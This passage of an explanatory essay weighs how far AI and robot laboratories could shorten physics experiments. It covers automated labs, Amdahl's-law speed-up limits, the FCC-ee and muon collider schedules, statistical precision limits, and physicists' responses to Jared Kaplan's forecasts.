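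Glutamate had not affected yeast's resistance to formic acid as predicted, so the system looked for other chemicals in the cells that might explain the results. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked candidate that the laboratory had in stock. Yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7 per cent better for each millimolar of aminoadipate, an effect that the researchers believe nobody had shown before. They caution that both chemicals are very toxic to yeast on their own, which may have distorted the result.

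Brunnsåker and colleagues say that people supplied no ideas beyond defining the system's scope and limits. But people prepared stock solutions, reviewed the experiments for safety and sometimes carried plates between machines. They also had to transfer files between computers that were not on the same network. This is close to level 3 on King's scale.

Better robots could remove much of this manual work. The larger limit is that a computer can generate hypotheses far faster than yeast can grow. Brunnsåker and colleagues want future versions to choose the most informative experiments. King told The Brighter Side of News, in *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, that people remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

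### How much faster robot laboratories are

One of the largest projects of 2026 connected an OpenAI agent to robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a company in Boston. The agent's goal was to make a protein more cheaply without using living cells. Over several rounds, it ran more than 36,000 different reactions and reached a cost 40 per cent below a published benchmark, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*.

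Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) reports that the work took six months and had not been peer reviewed. Ginkgo's founders told the station that people still need to provide the right questions and constraints. The 40 per cent figure measures the quality of the final recipe. To measure a speed-up, the companies would have to give human scientists the same robots and see how long the scientists took to find an equally good recipe.

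Most of the other reported gains also compare different things.

| System | Reported result | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | Cheapest to test a third to a half of the compounds | Testing all of them | Computer replay of stored results |
| A-Lab | About 100 times the speed | A human researcher | Press report with no method given |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | 40% lower production cost | A published benchmark | Preprint |
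| Lila Sciences, a start-up | About 1% of the development cost of a cancer treatment | The field's leading effort | Company case study |
| Argonne's laboratories | Not yet faster overall | A human scientist | The laboratory's own account |

A-Lab's figure of 100 is hard to interpret. A machine that runs all week works 168 hours, compared with a person's 40, so longer hours would account for a factor of 4.2. The remaining factor of about 24 would have to come from processing many samples at once, working faster or choosing better experiments. If most of it came from processing samples in parallel, A-Lab would produce far more data, but a single sample would still take as long to bake.

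Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, Scientific American reports. That is about 300 times as many per day as Adam could start, although the experiments are different. Recursion has several drug candidates in clinical trials, but the benefit remains unproven for most of the industry. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, argues that most Nobel-level discoveries depend more on intelligence than on the number of experiments. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells scientific reasoning, but discoveries from very fast screening machines have grown slowly, which gives it some support.

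Speed can also help indirectly. Ceder says that people lose interest when they have to wait three months for an answer, and that they ask different questions when answers come quickly. Governments are also investing in faster experiments. In December 2025, the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state.

### Jams, spills and missing hands

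When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, A-Lab's robots can't always recover. The system messages a graduate student, who can log in remotely, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. Unusual equipment also causes problems, and Ceder's team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it.

Even a low failure rate per step makes a failure likely in a long run. If a night's work involved 1,000 transfers and each independently succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, the laboratory would finish without a failure on only 37 per cent of nights. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a success rate of about 99.99 per cent per transfer.

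Sparkes and colleagues saw this kind of problem with Adam, writing that people could notice and correct a flawed plastic plate, a misplaced plate or a faulty instrument more easily than the robot could. They expected better hardware to help. Automatic checks can also catch some faults before a run. Argonne's researchers, for example, rehearse procedures with water or other harmless liquids before using the real chemicals, according to AZoM.

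Robots handle liquids best because pumps can measure them precisely and standard plates fit many machines. Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann (2025), in *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, write that most existing laboratory automation is rigid and limited to handling liquids. They add that scientists learn much of their skill by practice and rarely write it down. Their AI agent records experts on video and links what they do and say to the written instructions. This could give robots better instructions, but the robots would still need the dexterity to follow them.

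A general-purpose robot could in principle use equipment made for people, so laboratories would not have to redesign everything around it. However, A-Lab, Ginkgo and Argonne use arms, rails and grippers that do particular jobs in prepared spaces, so their results are weak evidence of how well a humanoid would work in an ordinary laboratory. Ginkgo puts each machine on a wheeled cart with its own arm, and staff can rearrange the carts for a new procedure. This makes the laboratory more flexible without needing a robot with a person's range of skills.

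Argonne's RoSA project will first compare humanoids with other robots in simulation. Simulation can show whether a robot's arm reaches a shelf, but it is less reliable at predicting how the robot will handle sticky powder, a stiff lid or a cable that catches on a table. The useful figures will be how often each robot finishes a real task without help and how often it recovers from its own mistakes. Arslan thinks humanoids might be carrying out experiments in 10 to 15 years, but laboratories would still have to be able to buy them.

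### What carries over to physics

The area of physics most similar to this work is research on the physical properties of materials, because a laboratory can pass many samples through the same instruments. Argonne already has a robot laboratory for research on energy storage, quantum technology and microelectronics. It also plans to use a robot arm for experiments in a vacuum, since air would damage some of the materials. Physicists searching for a better superconductor or magnetic film could use much of A-Lab's approach, including its rule for picking the next sample.

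A physicist who builds one instrument has much less to gain from a robot. If engineers need 200 hours to teach a robot a step that takes a person ten minutes, the robot must repeat the step 1,200 times to make up for the teaching time, even if it needs no supervision. A-Lab and Ginkgo can repeat a step that often, but the group measuring gravity at NIST had to replace the disk in its pendulum only once. To save time on such work, robots would need to learn new tasks in minutes or hours, with little help from engineers.

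Once the instrument exists, automation becomes more attractive, as the Maryland diamond spectrometer shows. But the knowledge needed to run it may apply to only one laboratory. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* describes how experts have to translate their knowledge into code, which takes more effort as the apparatus becomes more complex. Language models can reduce that effort by reading manuals, diagrams and plots. They could help physics more than the earlier robots did, because the effort of writing code for a one-off instrument was never spread across thousands of users.

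Hidden faults, like the gas effect at NIST, are also harder to catch when an instrument is the only one of its kind. Biologists could check Adam's conclusions with other strains and by hand, but physicists may have to build a second instrument to get an independent check.

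## How far can AI shorten experiments that take years to build and run?

Faster design work and faster robots may not bring a result forward by much, because researchers also have to wait for funding, permits, tunnel construction and data collection. This is the main argument against short timelines for experimental physics. Its strength depends on how much of a project's time is spent thinking.

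### The formula for the total speed-up

Let p be the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster AI makes that share. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the part AI can't touch still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it.

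The table applies the formula to two invented projects. Thinking takes a third of the time in the collider project and four fifths in the benchtop project.

| Project | Thinking twice as fast | Thinking ten times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider, 30 years, p = 1/3 | 25 years (1.2 times) | 21 years (1.4 times) | 20 years (1.5 times) |
| Benchtop, 5 years, p = 0.8 | 3 years (1.7 times) | 1.4 years (3.6 times) | 1 year (5 times) |

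For the collider, going from tenfold faster thinking to instant thinking saves only one more year, so even AI that thinks a million times faster than people would hardly change the date of the first collision compared with AI that thinks ten times faster. The benchtop team has more to gain, though real projects may fall short of p = 0.8. Schlamminger's advice to spend four years out of six thinking about how to measure G implies p = 2/3, which limits the speedup to a factor of three.

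The formula assumes that the stages happen one after another. If two stages overlap, speeding up the shorter one may save no time. The formula also assumes that better thinking does not change the physical work, which is often false. For example, a faulty connection at the Large Hadron Collider led to more than a year of repairs, and spotting it beforehand would have saved that time. Most replies to the bottleneck argument dispute this second assumption.

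### The schedule for CERN's next collider

The Future Circular Collider shows how the time divides in a real project. Its first stage, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. In May 2026 the CERN Council made FCC-ee the preferred option for CERN's next flagship machine, but did not approve it. CERN's managers must first find a workable way to pay for it, and the Council wants to be able to decide by 2028, taking into account public consultations in France and Switzerland (CERN, 2026).

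The later dates below come from the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025).

| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| Conceptual and feasibility studies | 2014–2025 |
| Council decision | By 2028 |
| Technical design report | 2032 |
| Tunnel and other civil engineering | 2033–2041 |
| Installation of technical infrastructure | 2039–2043 |
| Installation of the accelerator | 2041–2045 |
| Commissioning | 2042–2047 |
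| Regular data-taking | 2048–2062 |

The collider would begin regular data-taking 21 years after the start of 2027, with the first six years spent on design and approval and the other 15 on building and commissioning. If AI eliminated the first six years, the collider would be ready 1.4 times as fast. Including the 15 years of data-taking, the whole project would be finished 1.2 times as fast.

Even that overstates how much AI could help, because much of the work before 2033 isn't thinking. Engineers have to investigate the rock, and the French and Swiss authorities have to authorise the project. According to the feasibility report, this preparation affects the schedule most, followed by the digging and installation. On these dates, tunnelling would have been under way for about three years by January 2036, Kaplan's deadline for AI to be building any collider.

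FCC-ee would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs over about 15 years, according to slides from a June meeting at Beijing's Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP, 2026). The slides also list three billion euros for FCC-ee in the European Union's draft budget for 2028 to 2034. CERN also needs political support. Its Council has 25 member states, according to *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) from Nikhef, the Dutch national institute for particle physics.

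### The muon collider's longer wait

American physicists' preferred machine, a muon collider, is much less mature. A muon at rest lasts 2.2 millionths of a second on average, so the collider would have to produce muons, squeeze them into a compact beam (a step called "cooling"), accelerate them and make them collide before too many decay. Nobody has yet carried out the whole sequence in one system.

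*Muon Collider* (Palmer, Schulte and Shiltsev, 2026) describes an international plan with about seven years of research, seven to ten years of demonstrations, five years of preparation and nine years of construction. Those phases add up to 28 to 31 years. *The Muon Collider*, an earlier account by the International Muon Collider Collaboration (2025), puts approval in the mid-2030s and the first physics before 2050.

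A study group from American national laboratories expects the work to take longer than Palmer's plan does. *Report of the National Lab Accelerator Study Group for a Muon Collider* (Gourlay, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 20 years to a technical design report and about 30 to the start of construction, whereas in Palmer's plan construction could start after 19 to 22 years. Well-informed groups therefore differ by roughly a decade on when construction could start, even with no assumptions about AI.

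Lack of money is already delaying the work, although all these schedules assume it won't. Gourlay and colleagues write that substantial American funding is "not imminent", because the country is committed to other particle-physics projects. Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that European plans for 2027 to 2031 spread the first three or four years of the research over a longer period.

AI could help with the design and simulation. Gourlay and colleagues expect AI design tools to help set realistic performance targets and research priorities. But most of their 20-year programme is hardware testing. In the first five years, teams would test target materials, run magnets at high fields and operate the accelerating cavities inside strong magnetic fields. By the second decade, they would run a high-power target and part of a cooling channel.

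The target shows why these tests are hard to speed up. It has to withstand pulses of protons with an average power of several megawatts, and engineers want each target to last about a year. No existing facility can fully reproduce those conditions, and even once one can, the most direct way to find out whether a target lasts a year is to run it for a year. A stronger beam could damage it sooner, but perhaps in a different way than normal operation would.

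The problems also depend on one another. A change in the length of the proton pulse affects the target, which affects the muon beam that the cooling channel receives. Gourlay and colleagues conclude that engineers can't develop the parts independently. This limits how much work many AI designers could do in parallel.

### Why precision takes so much data

Once an experiment is running, it may need years of data to reach the precision physicists want. When measurements vary at random and independently, the error in their average is

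error = σ / √N

where σ is the typical random variation in one measurement and N is the number of measurements. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times the data. A team that reaches an error of 10 units in one month will need four months to reach 5 units and 100 months to reach 1 unit. No amount of intelligence changes the square root while the measurements and the instrument stay the same.

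The same rule applies to counting events at colliders. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) reports that FCC-ee should produce about 2.7 million Higgs bosons over its whole programme. A decay that happens once in 5,000 Higgs bosons would give physicists about 540 examples at most, with a random error of about 1/√540, or 4.3 per cent. To halve that error, they would have to make Higgs bosons for four times as long at the same rate.

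A better instrument can overcome the limit by reducing σ, the random variation in each measurement. If a new design halves σ, the team needs only a quarter of the data for the same precision. Doubling the size of the effect has the same benefit. AI-generated designs could therefore save more time in running an experiment than in planning it, if the real instrument performs as well as the simulated one.

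Better analysis can also help if the old analysis wasted information. Suppose a search finds 100 wanted events mixed with 300 unwanted ones. Even if physicists know the average number of unwanted events exactly, the random error in the signal is √400/100, or 20 per cent. If software could remove all 300 unwanted events without losing any wanted ones, the error would fall to √100/100, or 10 per cent, the same improvement as running the machine four times as long. At the Large Hadron Collider, AI already classifies collisions more accurately than human-made algorithms, according to Wolchover.

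But this kind of gain ends once the software keeps every wanted event and rejects every unwanted one. The remaining error then comes from the limited number of events, and only more events will reduce it. Palmer and colleagues expect this limit to apply when a muon collider measures how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself. They expect a precision of 15 to 20 per cent from an initial, lower-energy collider, and 4 to 5 per cent from the full machine, which would collect ten times as much data at higher energy.

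Systematic errors, such as the gas effect at NIST, push every measurement the same way. More data makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error, so AI might save years by suggesting the cause early.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, is the best-known attempt by an AI executive to weigh these limits against the power of AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in five to ten years.

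He borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a project may gain just as little from extra intelligence if it lacks something else. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow, hardware responds and people answer messages at their own pace. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
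- **Missing data.** Intelligence can't replace a measurement that nobody has made.
- **Complexity.** Small errors in a chaotic system grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead.
- **Human rules and habits.** Laws, clinical trials and public reluctance slow down changes that would work technically.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

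Amodei uses particle physics as his example of missing data. Physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. He is thus more cautious about the field than his colleague Kaplan.

Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argues that much of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

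He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. But he doubts AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because each experiment takes time and researchers must repeat some steps before they get them right.

His tenfold estimate refers to the rate of discovery in a whole field. A field can make ten times as many discoveries by running ten times as many projects, even if each project takes as long as before. Faster thinking alone could shorten a single project tenfold only if thinking took up at least 90 per cent of the project's time.

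CRISPR is also a favourable example. The Higgs boson is closer to the opposite, since theorists proposed it in 1964 and experimenters did not find it until 2012. More ingenuity might have produced a suitable collider sooner, but physicists knew what they were looking for during most of those 48 years. Neither example represents all of physics, and Amodei gives no estimate for the field.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that Amodei is too cautious, because nobody can be confident that most of the bottlenecks he describes have no workaround. This is a fair objection to treating his limits as permanent, but it doesn't show how long the workarounds would take, which we need to know for a forecast. Amodei himself expects intelligence to get around many limits gradually, for example by inventing experiments that no longer need live animals.

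### Running more experiments at once

King expects AI to let thousands of artificial scientists work together on a single problem. If a question requires ten independent month-long experiments, ten sets of equipment can answer it in one month instead of ten. Four identical instruments can collect four times as much data as one in the same time, which halves the random error, though any fault in their shared design will affect them all.

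Experiments that depend on earlier results are harder to run at the same time. If a chain of ten experiments has two possible outcomes at each step, and each outcome leads to a different next experiment, there are 1,023 possible experiments. A laboratory that ran them all at once would finish in one round instead of ten, but would do about 100 times as much work. That may be practical when each experiment is a drop of liquid on a plastic plate, but not when each one requires a prototype magnet.

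A collider can run a few experiments in parallel, as robot laboratories do with many samples. FCC-ee would supply collisions to four experiments at once, but none of them could take data until the ring they share was built and running.

### Replacing trials with simulation

Simulation can reduce the physical part of a project, which the simple formula holds fixed. Suppose ten of the 30-year collider's 20 physical years go to building and testing prototypes. If simulation let engineers skip half that work, the project would take 15 years with instant thinking. The overall speed-up would be 2 instead of 1.5.

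Amodei hopes for a similar saving in medicine, where better laboratory models or simulations might reduce the number of clinical trials. He also points out that drugs with large effects can be tested in smaller trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. The same statistics apply in physics, where detecting an effect twice as large takes a quarter of the data. But experimenters can't change the size of a natural effect, so they can only make their instruments respond to it more strongly.

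Engineers can trust a simulation only as far as they have tested it. Gourlay and colleagues therefore want many small experiments early in the muon programme, each checking part of the simulation before anyone pays for a large machine. AI might need fewer of these checks than people do if it learns more from each one. Skipping them would be risky because the programme exists to find out whether the parts work together.

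### Cheaper machines

A cheaper design may save time by getting government funding sooner. Palmer and colleagues cite an estimate of 12 to 18 billion dollars for a full-energy muon collider and 30 to 50 billion for a very large proton collider. Both figures are in 2021 prices and exclude a reserve for overruns. One version of the muon collider, at CERN, would reuse two existing tunnels and need a new ring less than ten kilometres in circumference. That would avoid most of the digging that dominates the FCC-ee schedule, but physicists would first have to make muon cooling work.

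Some colliders that are cheaper to build would take longer to collect the same amount of data. LEP3, another proposal, would put an electron–positron collider in the tunnel of the Large Hadron Collider. Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues (2025) report in *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* that it would collect roughly a tenth as much data a year as FCC-ee. After the same running time, its random errors would be about 3.2 times as large. LEP3 would need about 150 years to match 15 years of FCC-ee data.

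AI might find a design that avoids this trade-off, as people have tried to do with muon colliders. It could search quickly on a computer, but showing that an unfamiliar machine works could take longer than building a familiar one, a difficulty muon colliders face now.

### Robots that build robots

A more radical reply is that AI could multiply the physical workforce. In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill call this an "industrial explosion". Robots and automated factories would make more robots and factories, which would make still more, so the amount of physical work done would grow exponentially.

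One scenario for growth in the physical economy has three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without human labour, and finally factories build products with atomic precision. In the fastest case, the physical economy doubles every week. Natural resources are one of the limits on growth in this scenario.

A thousandfold increase in the number of capable machines takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years if the number doubled every year and ten weeks if it doubled every week. With a thousand times as many machines, a collider laboratory could build every prototype at the same time and install magnets along the whole tunnel as soon as the tunnel was ready.

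But compound growth can't begin until machines can do every step of making more machines, including repairs, or until people do the steps that machines can't. Today's robot laboratories still need a person, often a graduate student, to fix a jammed rack. If such growth began around 2040, it would be too late to speed up most of the tunneling for the FCC-ee, although it might help with installing the accelerator. It could help much more with a muon collider whose construction starts in the 2050s.

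Some delays would also remain even with more machines. Only so many robots fit in a narrow tunnel, and a target that must survive for a year still needs a long test. Governments that control the land could delay robots as easily as human workers.

### Models in which the slowest task sets the pace

Many economists are sceptical of explosive growth for a reason that resembles the speed-up formula. If an economy needs many different tasks and one can't easily replace another, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Automating the others makes them cheap and plentiful, so a larger share of spending goes to the tasks that are hard to improve. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017).

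A standard equation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let T be the amount of thinking in an experiment and W the amount of physical work, both equal to 1 today. Output is

Y = (a × T^ρ + (1 − a) × W^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on thinking and ρ measures how easily thinking can replace physical work. If ρ is below zero, the two are poor substitutes. If ρ is between zero and 1, they are good ones.

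At ρ = −1, with W fixed at 1, the equation becomes the speed-up formula, with a in place of p and T in place of s. If a is 1/3 and AI supplies 100 times as much thinking, output rises by a factor of only 1.49, and more thinking can never raise it by more than a factor of 1.5. At ρ = 0.5, the same extra thinking raises output by a factor of 16, and output has no upper limit as thinking increases.

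People who expect AI to replace trials with simulation are in effect arguing for a higher ρ. Forethought's researchers argue that W will grow as well, which would raise the ceiling. An economist can reply that the model should then include a third ingredient, such as permission to dig or time for materials to age, and that this ingredient will become the slowest.

We can't tell from the model who is right, because nobody has measured ρ for physics experiments. Its value probably depends on the time span. A laboratory with too few magnets can't do much with extra ideas in a single year, but over 20 years it might use them to find a design that needs fewer magnets. The bottleneck argument is therefore stronger against forecasts for the next few years than against forecasts for the 2040s.

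### Which limits are physical and which are choices

Few of the years in the collider schedules follow directly from physical law. The second stage of the Future Circular Collider would replace FCC-ee with a proton collider in the same tunnel, starting in the mid-2070s. Arduini and colleagues estimate that CERN could start a proton collider in the mid-2050s if it built that machine before FCC-ee and only technical work limited the pace. The 20-year difference comes from the order in which CERN wants to build the machines and from the money available.

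Staffing is also partly a choice, because CERN could free people earlier by stopping the Large Hadron Collider sooner, although it would lose data that it has spent heavily to obtain. Much of the hardest installation for a new collider has to wait until the current machine's programme is ending, in 2041. Building any of the three electron–positron colliders that Arduini's group compares most closely would take 10,000 to 15,000 person-years of work, not counting contractors. AI could relieve the shortage of engineers and planners much sooner than the shortage of people who can connect magnets.

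Approval is also a human decision, and AI may not speed it up much. AI could draft a funding plan for FCC-ee in an afternoon, but governments would still have to agree to pay and residents would still want to be consulted. Some of that delay is useful because mistakes about a tunnel or a budget are hard to undo. Amodei thinks many human rules are inefficient, but he still expects a well-behaved AI to work within them and help people improve them.

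Physical limits and human choices both affect how long tunnelling and data-taking last. The rock limits how fast one boring machine can advance, while the budget limits how many machines work at once. For data-taking, the square-root law is fixed, but people choose the precision they want, the number of detectors and how much electricity to buy. By Palmer's figures, a full-energy muon collider could collect its target amount of data in about two and a half years at full performance, after roughly three decades of preparation.

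The firmest limits come from particular materials and processes. AI can't speed up a pendulum that takes 13 minutes to swing, and researchers can't safely infer a year of radiation damage from a week of it unless someone has checked that the two agree. A team can sometimes choose another instrument, such as a stiffer pendulum that swings faster. But a stiffer pendulum twists less in response to the same force, which makes a small signal harder to see.

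Benchtop groups depend on fewer outside decisions than large international projects do. A laboratory head can approve a new design the same day and order parts without the agreement of multiple governments. If AI shortens physics experiments, it should do so first in these groups, with results arriving in months instead of years.

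## How have physicists and other commentators answered these predictions?

The replies to Kaplan's interview with Quanta Magazine came mainly from theorists, who focused on his forecast about theoretical physics and said little about his claim that AI will build colliders. Some doubted that AI would become good enough to do their work. Others assumed for the sake of argument that it would, and asked who would lose their jobs, who would train the next physicists and who would be responsible for the results. Two prominent critics became more impressed by the technology during 2026, though neither has endorsed Kaplan's forecast.

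### Ordinary papers and great ones

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a longstanding critic of string theory, presented Kaplan as a prime example of AI hype in his blog post *Various and Sundry* (Woit, 2026). He thinks AI will very probably match or beat people at writing the bad papers that, in his opinion, have dominated the field for years. He considers it much less likely to match the papers Witten wrote at his peak, such as the work that won him a Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize. Woit saw little point in debating Kaplan's prediction because it allowed only a couple of years.

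This is largely compatible with Kaplan's 50 per cent forecast that AI would mostly replace theorists, because most theorists don't write papers like Witten's best. If AI could do the ordinary work, universities might employ fewer people even if it never produced a great idea. But if Woit is right about the quality of that work, automating it would do little for physics.

In May, Woit predicted in *Some Notes on AI* that agents would soon be better than people at the field's "ever-more irrelevant calculations". He still thought Kaplan's forecast unlikely, and admitted that he was largely avoiding learning about AI in any depth. In the summer, according to his posts leading up to *AI and Chiral Fermions* (October 2026), he asked a recent agent about his own work and found it far more capable than he had expected. He decided to try using agents for simple calculations and to explain things he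 didn't understand.

He still had doubts about deep discoveries. In October, Nathaniel Craig posted a 123-page paper written with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Craig had praised the gluon paper in February and was by then spending a year at OpenAI. The new paper is about lattice gauge theory, in which physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid so they can define and calculate a theory's predictions. This works well for the strong force but not for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Martin Lüscher solved a simplified version of the problem in 1998, and Craig and the model extended his method to some harder cases, including the one the Standard Model needs.

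Woit calls the result a modest advance that won't make practical calculations possible. Physicists had largely abandoned Lüscher's approach, and he knows of only three papers by others that took it further in the past 25 years. He doubts that applying AI to a programme that stalled for good reason will produce anything interesting. However, people can't always tell in advance whether a programme stalled because the idea was poor or because the work was too laborious, and AI could make it easier to find out. Woit also notes that Craig had apparently never published on lattice theory before, so the model helped him to work outside his speciality.

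### What happens to students

Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, told Wolchover that "AI is making people worse at physics". She notices chatbots making mistakes and thinks students have come to rely on them too much. She wants people to read textbooks and think of new solutions to the hierarchy problem, the puzzle of why the Higgs boson is so much lighter than the energy scale of quantum gravity.

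Her objection would matter even if AI became very good at physics, as long as someone still had to check its work. Physicists learn to recognise wrong answers partly by producing them and finding out why they are wrong. If agents take over that work, fewer people may be able to tell in ten years' time when an agent is wrong. Matthew Schwartz, who welcomes the technology, acknowledges in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) that the routine work he now gives to Claude is one of the main ways graduate students learn.

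Sarah Demers, the Yale experimentalist who works on Mu2e, is more open-minded about which skills students will need. She told Quanta Magazine that some American doctoral programmes once required physicists to read German because important papers were written in it. A new undergraduate in her group might have needed five months to make a meaningful plot. With AI handling the code and data formats, that student could start learning how to choose a question and answer it much earlier.

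But Demers also shares Cesarotti's worry. Colleagues tell her that a language model can help an expert refine ideas, and she thinks using one this way would be risky for someone who can't yet tell when the model is going wrong. As a graduate student she often felt humiliated when she had to ask people how things worked, but she learned a lot from those conversations.

Neither physicist offers measurements. A department could collect some by planting an error in a calculation and comparing how often students trained with and without AI find it.

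Cesarotti calls the claim that particle physics was dead a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people listened and the field shrank as talented researchers left. Kaplan's forecast could have a similar effect. If students believe that theorists will be obsolete by 2029, fewer will start a doctorate, whether or not AI can do the work.

### Grants, hiring and the customs of each field

Matt von Hippel, the former amplitudes researcher who writes 4gravitons, instead assumed for the sake of argument that Kaplan was right about the technology and that within three years AI could reliably write papers as appealing as Witten's. He concluded that what would then happen to physicists depends on society.

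He points out that universities hire theorists in areas that their existing researchers find promising, rather than looking for the cheapest source of papers. They have some money for people and some for equipment, and they prefer people who can win grants, which an AI system can't apply for. Theorists might choose to hand most of their research to AI, but he expects some subfields to embrace this and others to forbid it, with "battles and scandals and embarrassments aplenty".

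The weak point in this argument is that governments can cut a budget without asking physicists. Von Hippel accepts this, and expects people who already want cuts to use AI as a justification long before it can do Witten's job. Theorists could then lose their jobs, leaving their research undone, and this could happen sooner than the job losses from automation that Kaplan describes.

Von Hippel's argument is also weaker when outsiders pay for the research. He had considered this possibility, since he wrote for a wealthy enthusiast whose foundation is trying to build an "AI Physicist". He predicted that such projects would focus on topics their backers had heard of, so they would also advance unevenly.

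A test came within months. On 7 August, 4 gravitons observed in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026) that scholars tend to doubt AI until it reaches their own speciality. He risked doing the same by writing that he would "really start to worry" if AI solved one of the big outstanding problems in amplitudes. On 1 September, 25 days later, Anthropic had a nine-loop answer ready for Lance Dixon to check, too soon for any hiring committee, grant panel or subfield rule to have slowed it down.

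The episode still supports part of von Hippel's view, because physicists chose the problem and a specialist had to confirm the answer. According to 4 gravitons, the idea for his challenge came largely from Anastasia Volovich, who had proposed the nine-loop calculation at a conference in June as a benchmark for any "AI takeover". Anthropic then picked a problem that a well-known blogger had publicly dared AI companies to solve.

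A larger effort in mathematics counts against his expectation that outsiders will stick to famous topics. Woit recounts that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. A company can evidently cover a field broadly if the field has a long list of well-defined questions. Theoretical physics has fewer such questions, and many of its answers are harder to check.

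After the nine-loop result, von Hippel wrote that AI companies probably couldn't have achieved it six months earlier. He doesn't claim that the technology has reached a limit, and he wrote that anyone who believes in one must argue for it.

Outsiders with money would find it much harder to take over experimental physics than theory. Anthropic needed only computers and a published method for the nine-loop calculation, but a rival to CERN would need land, permits and a tunnel. In describing the cost of a muon collider, Wolchover quoted Woit's joke that financing might not be a problem in a world run by "trillionaire tech bros". Even with the money, the collider would have to wait for the muon-cooling tests.

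### The neglected claim about colliders

A reader called mitchellporter commented under von Hippel's post that nobody was discussing Kaplan's prediction about colliders. He assumed Kaplan meant that robots would build them, and thought Kaplan must believe in something like a "technological singularity", in which superhuman AI transforms every activity very quickly.

Von Hippel replied that one person had questioned the prediction on social media. He accepted that Kaplan might only mean hiring contractors, but thought a prediction about robots "wouldn't be out of character". The two men then discussed whether a theory of everything would have practical uses, without asking whether either version of the prediction could happen by 2036.

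This neglect may be partly because the people who replied were mostly theorists, and Kaplan had told them they might be out of work in two years. Experimentalists have said less in public, at least about Kaplan, though an anonymous commenter on Woit's blog, who claims to belong to a large physics collaboration, calls his statement some of the most outrageous AI hype they have heard. The commenter writes that their collaboration uses machine learning in places, but people make all the top-level scientific decisions. They argue that those decisions involve too many subjective judgements, especially about systematic errors, for AI to do more than specific tasks under supervision.

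This is a fair description of how large collaborations work, but it is weaker as a forecast. Moreno and colleagues' agents made many such judgements when analysing archived collider data, although that work did not involve building anything.

Another anonymous commenter, under *Some Notes on AI*, fears that AI will replace experiments without being able to do them. The commenter says that the Genesis Mission is redirecting money for basic nuclear research towards private companies and projects that use AI, and that experimental groups expect to suffer. Readers can't verify the commenter's identity or inside knowledge, but a funding shift could plausibly have this effect, and the concern resembles von Hippel's warning about theorists.

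Tess Smidt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives a more detailed reason to expect slow and uneven change. In *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026), she argues that AI will not "solve" physics, because each branch has its own kinds of data, equipment and standards of proof. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have used neural networks since the 1990s and have built some that produce a decision in under 50 billionths of a second. They trust these networks because they continually check them against real collisions. LIGO's observing time is so valuable that researchers usually have to show that new methods work on stored data first. In both cases, specialists designed the software for one job.

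Language models weaken Smidt's argument somewhat, because much of the work of adapting software to a particular experiment is programming. Demers says coding assistants could speed up the fiddly work of getting data from ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN, into the right format. But faster programming doesn't shorten the months that a collaboration may spend testing a method before using it on the instrument.

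Demers has mixed views on AI. She calls its help with tuning Mu2e "a godsend", and her group has government money to experiment with agents there. Yet she has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT. She objects that companies trained them on other people's writing, probably including her own, without proper credit. This moral objection doesn't bear on how soon AI could do her job, but she also gives a scientific reason to care about credit. If physicists can't trace where an idea came from, she argues, they will lose track of which ideas are valid.

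She thinks AI is changing theory fastest, while experimentalists are "still playing" and working out what it can do.

### Physicists who welcome automation

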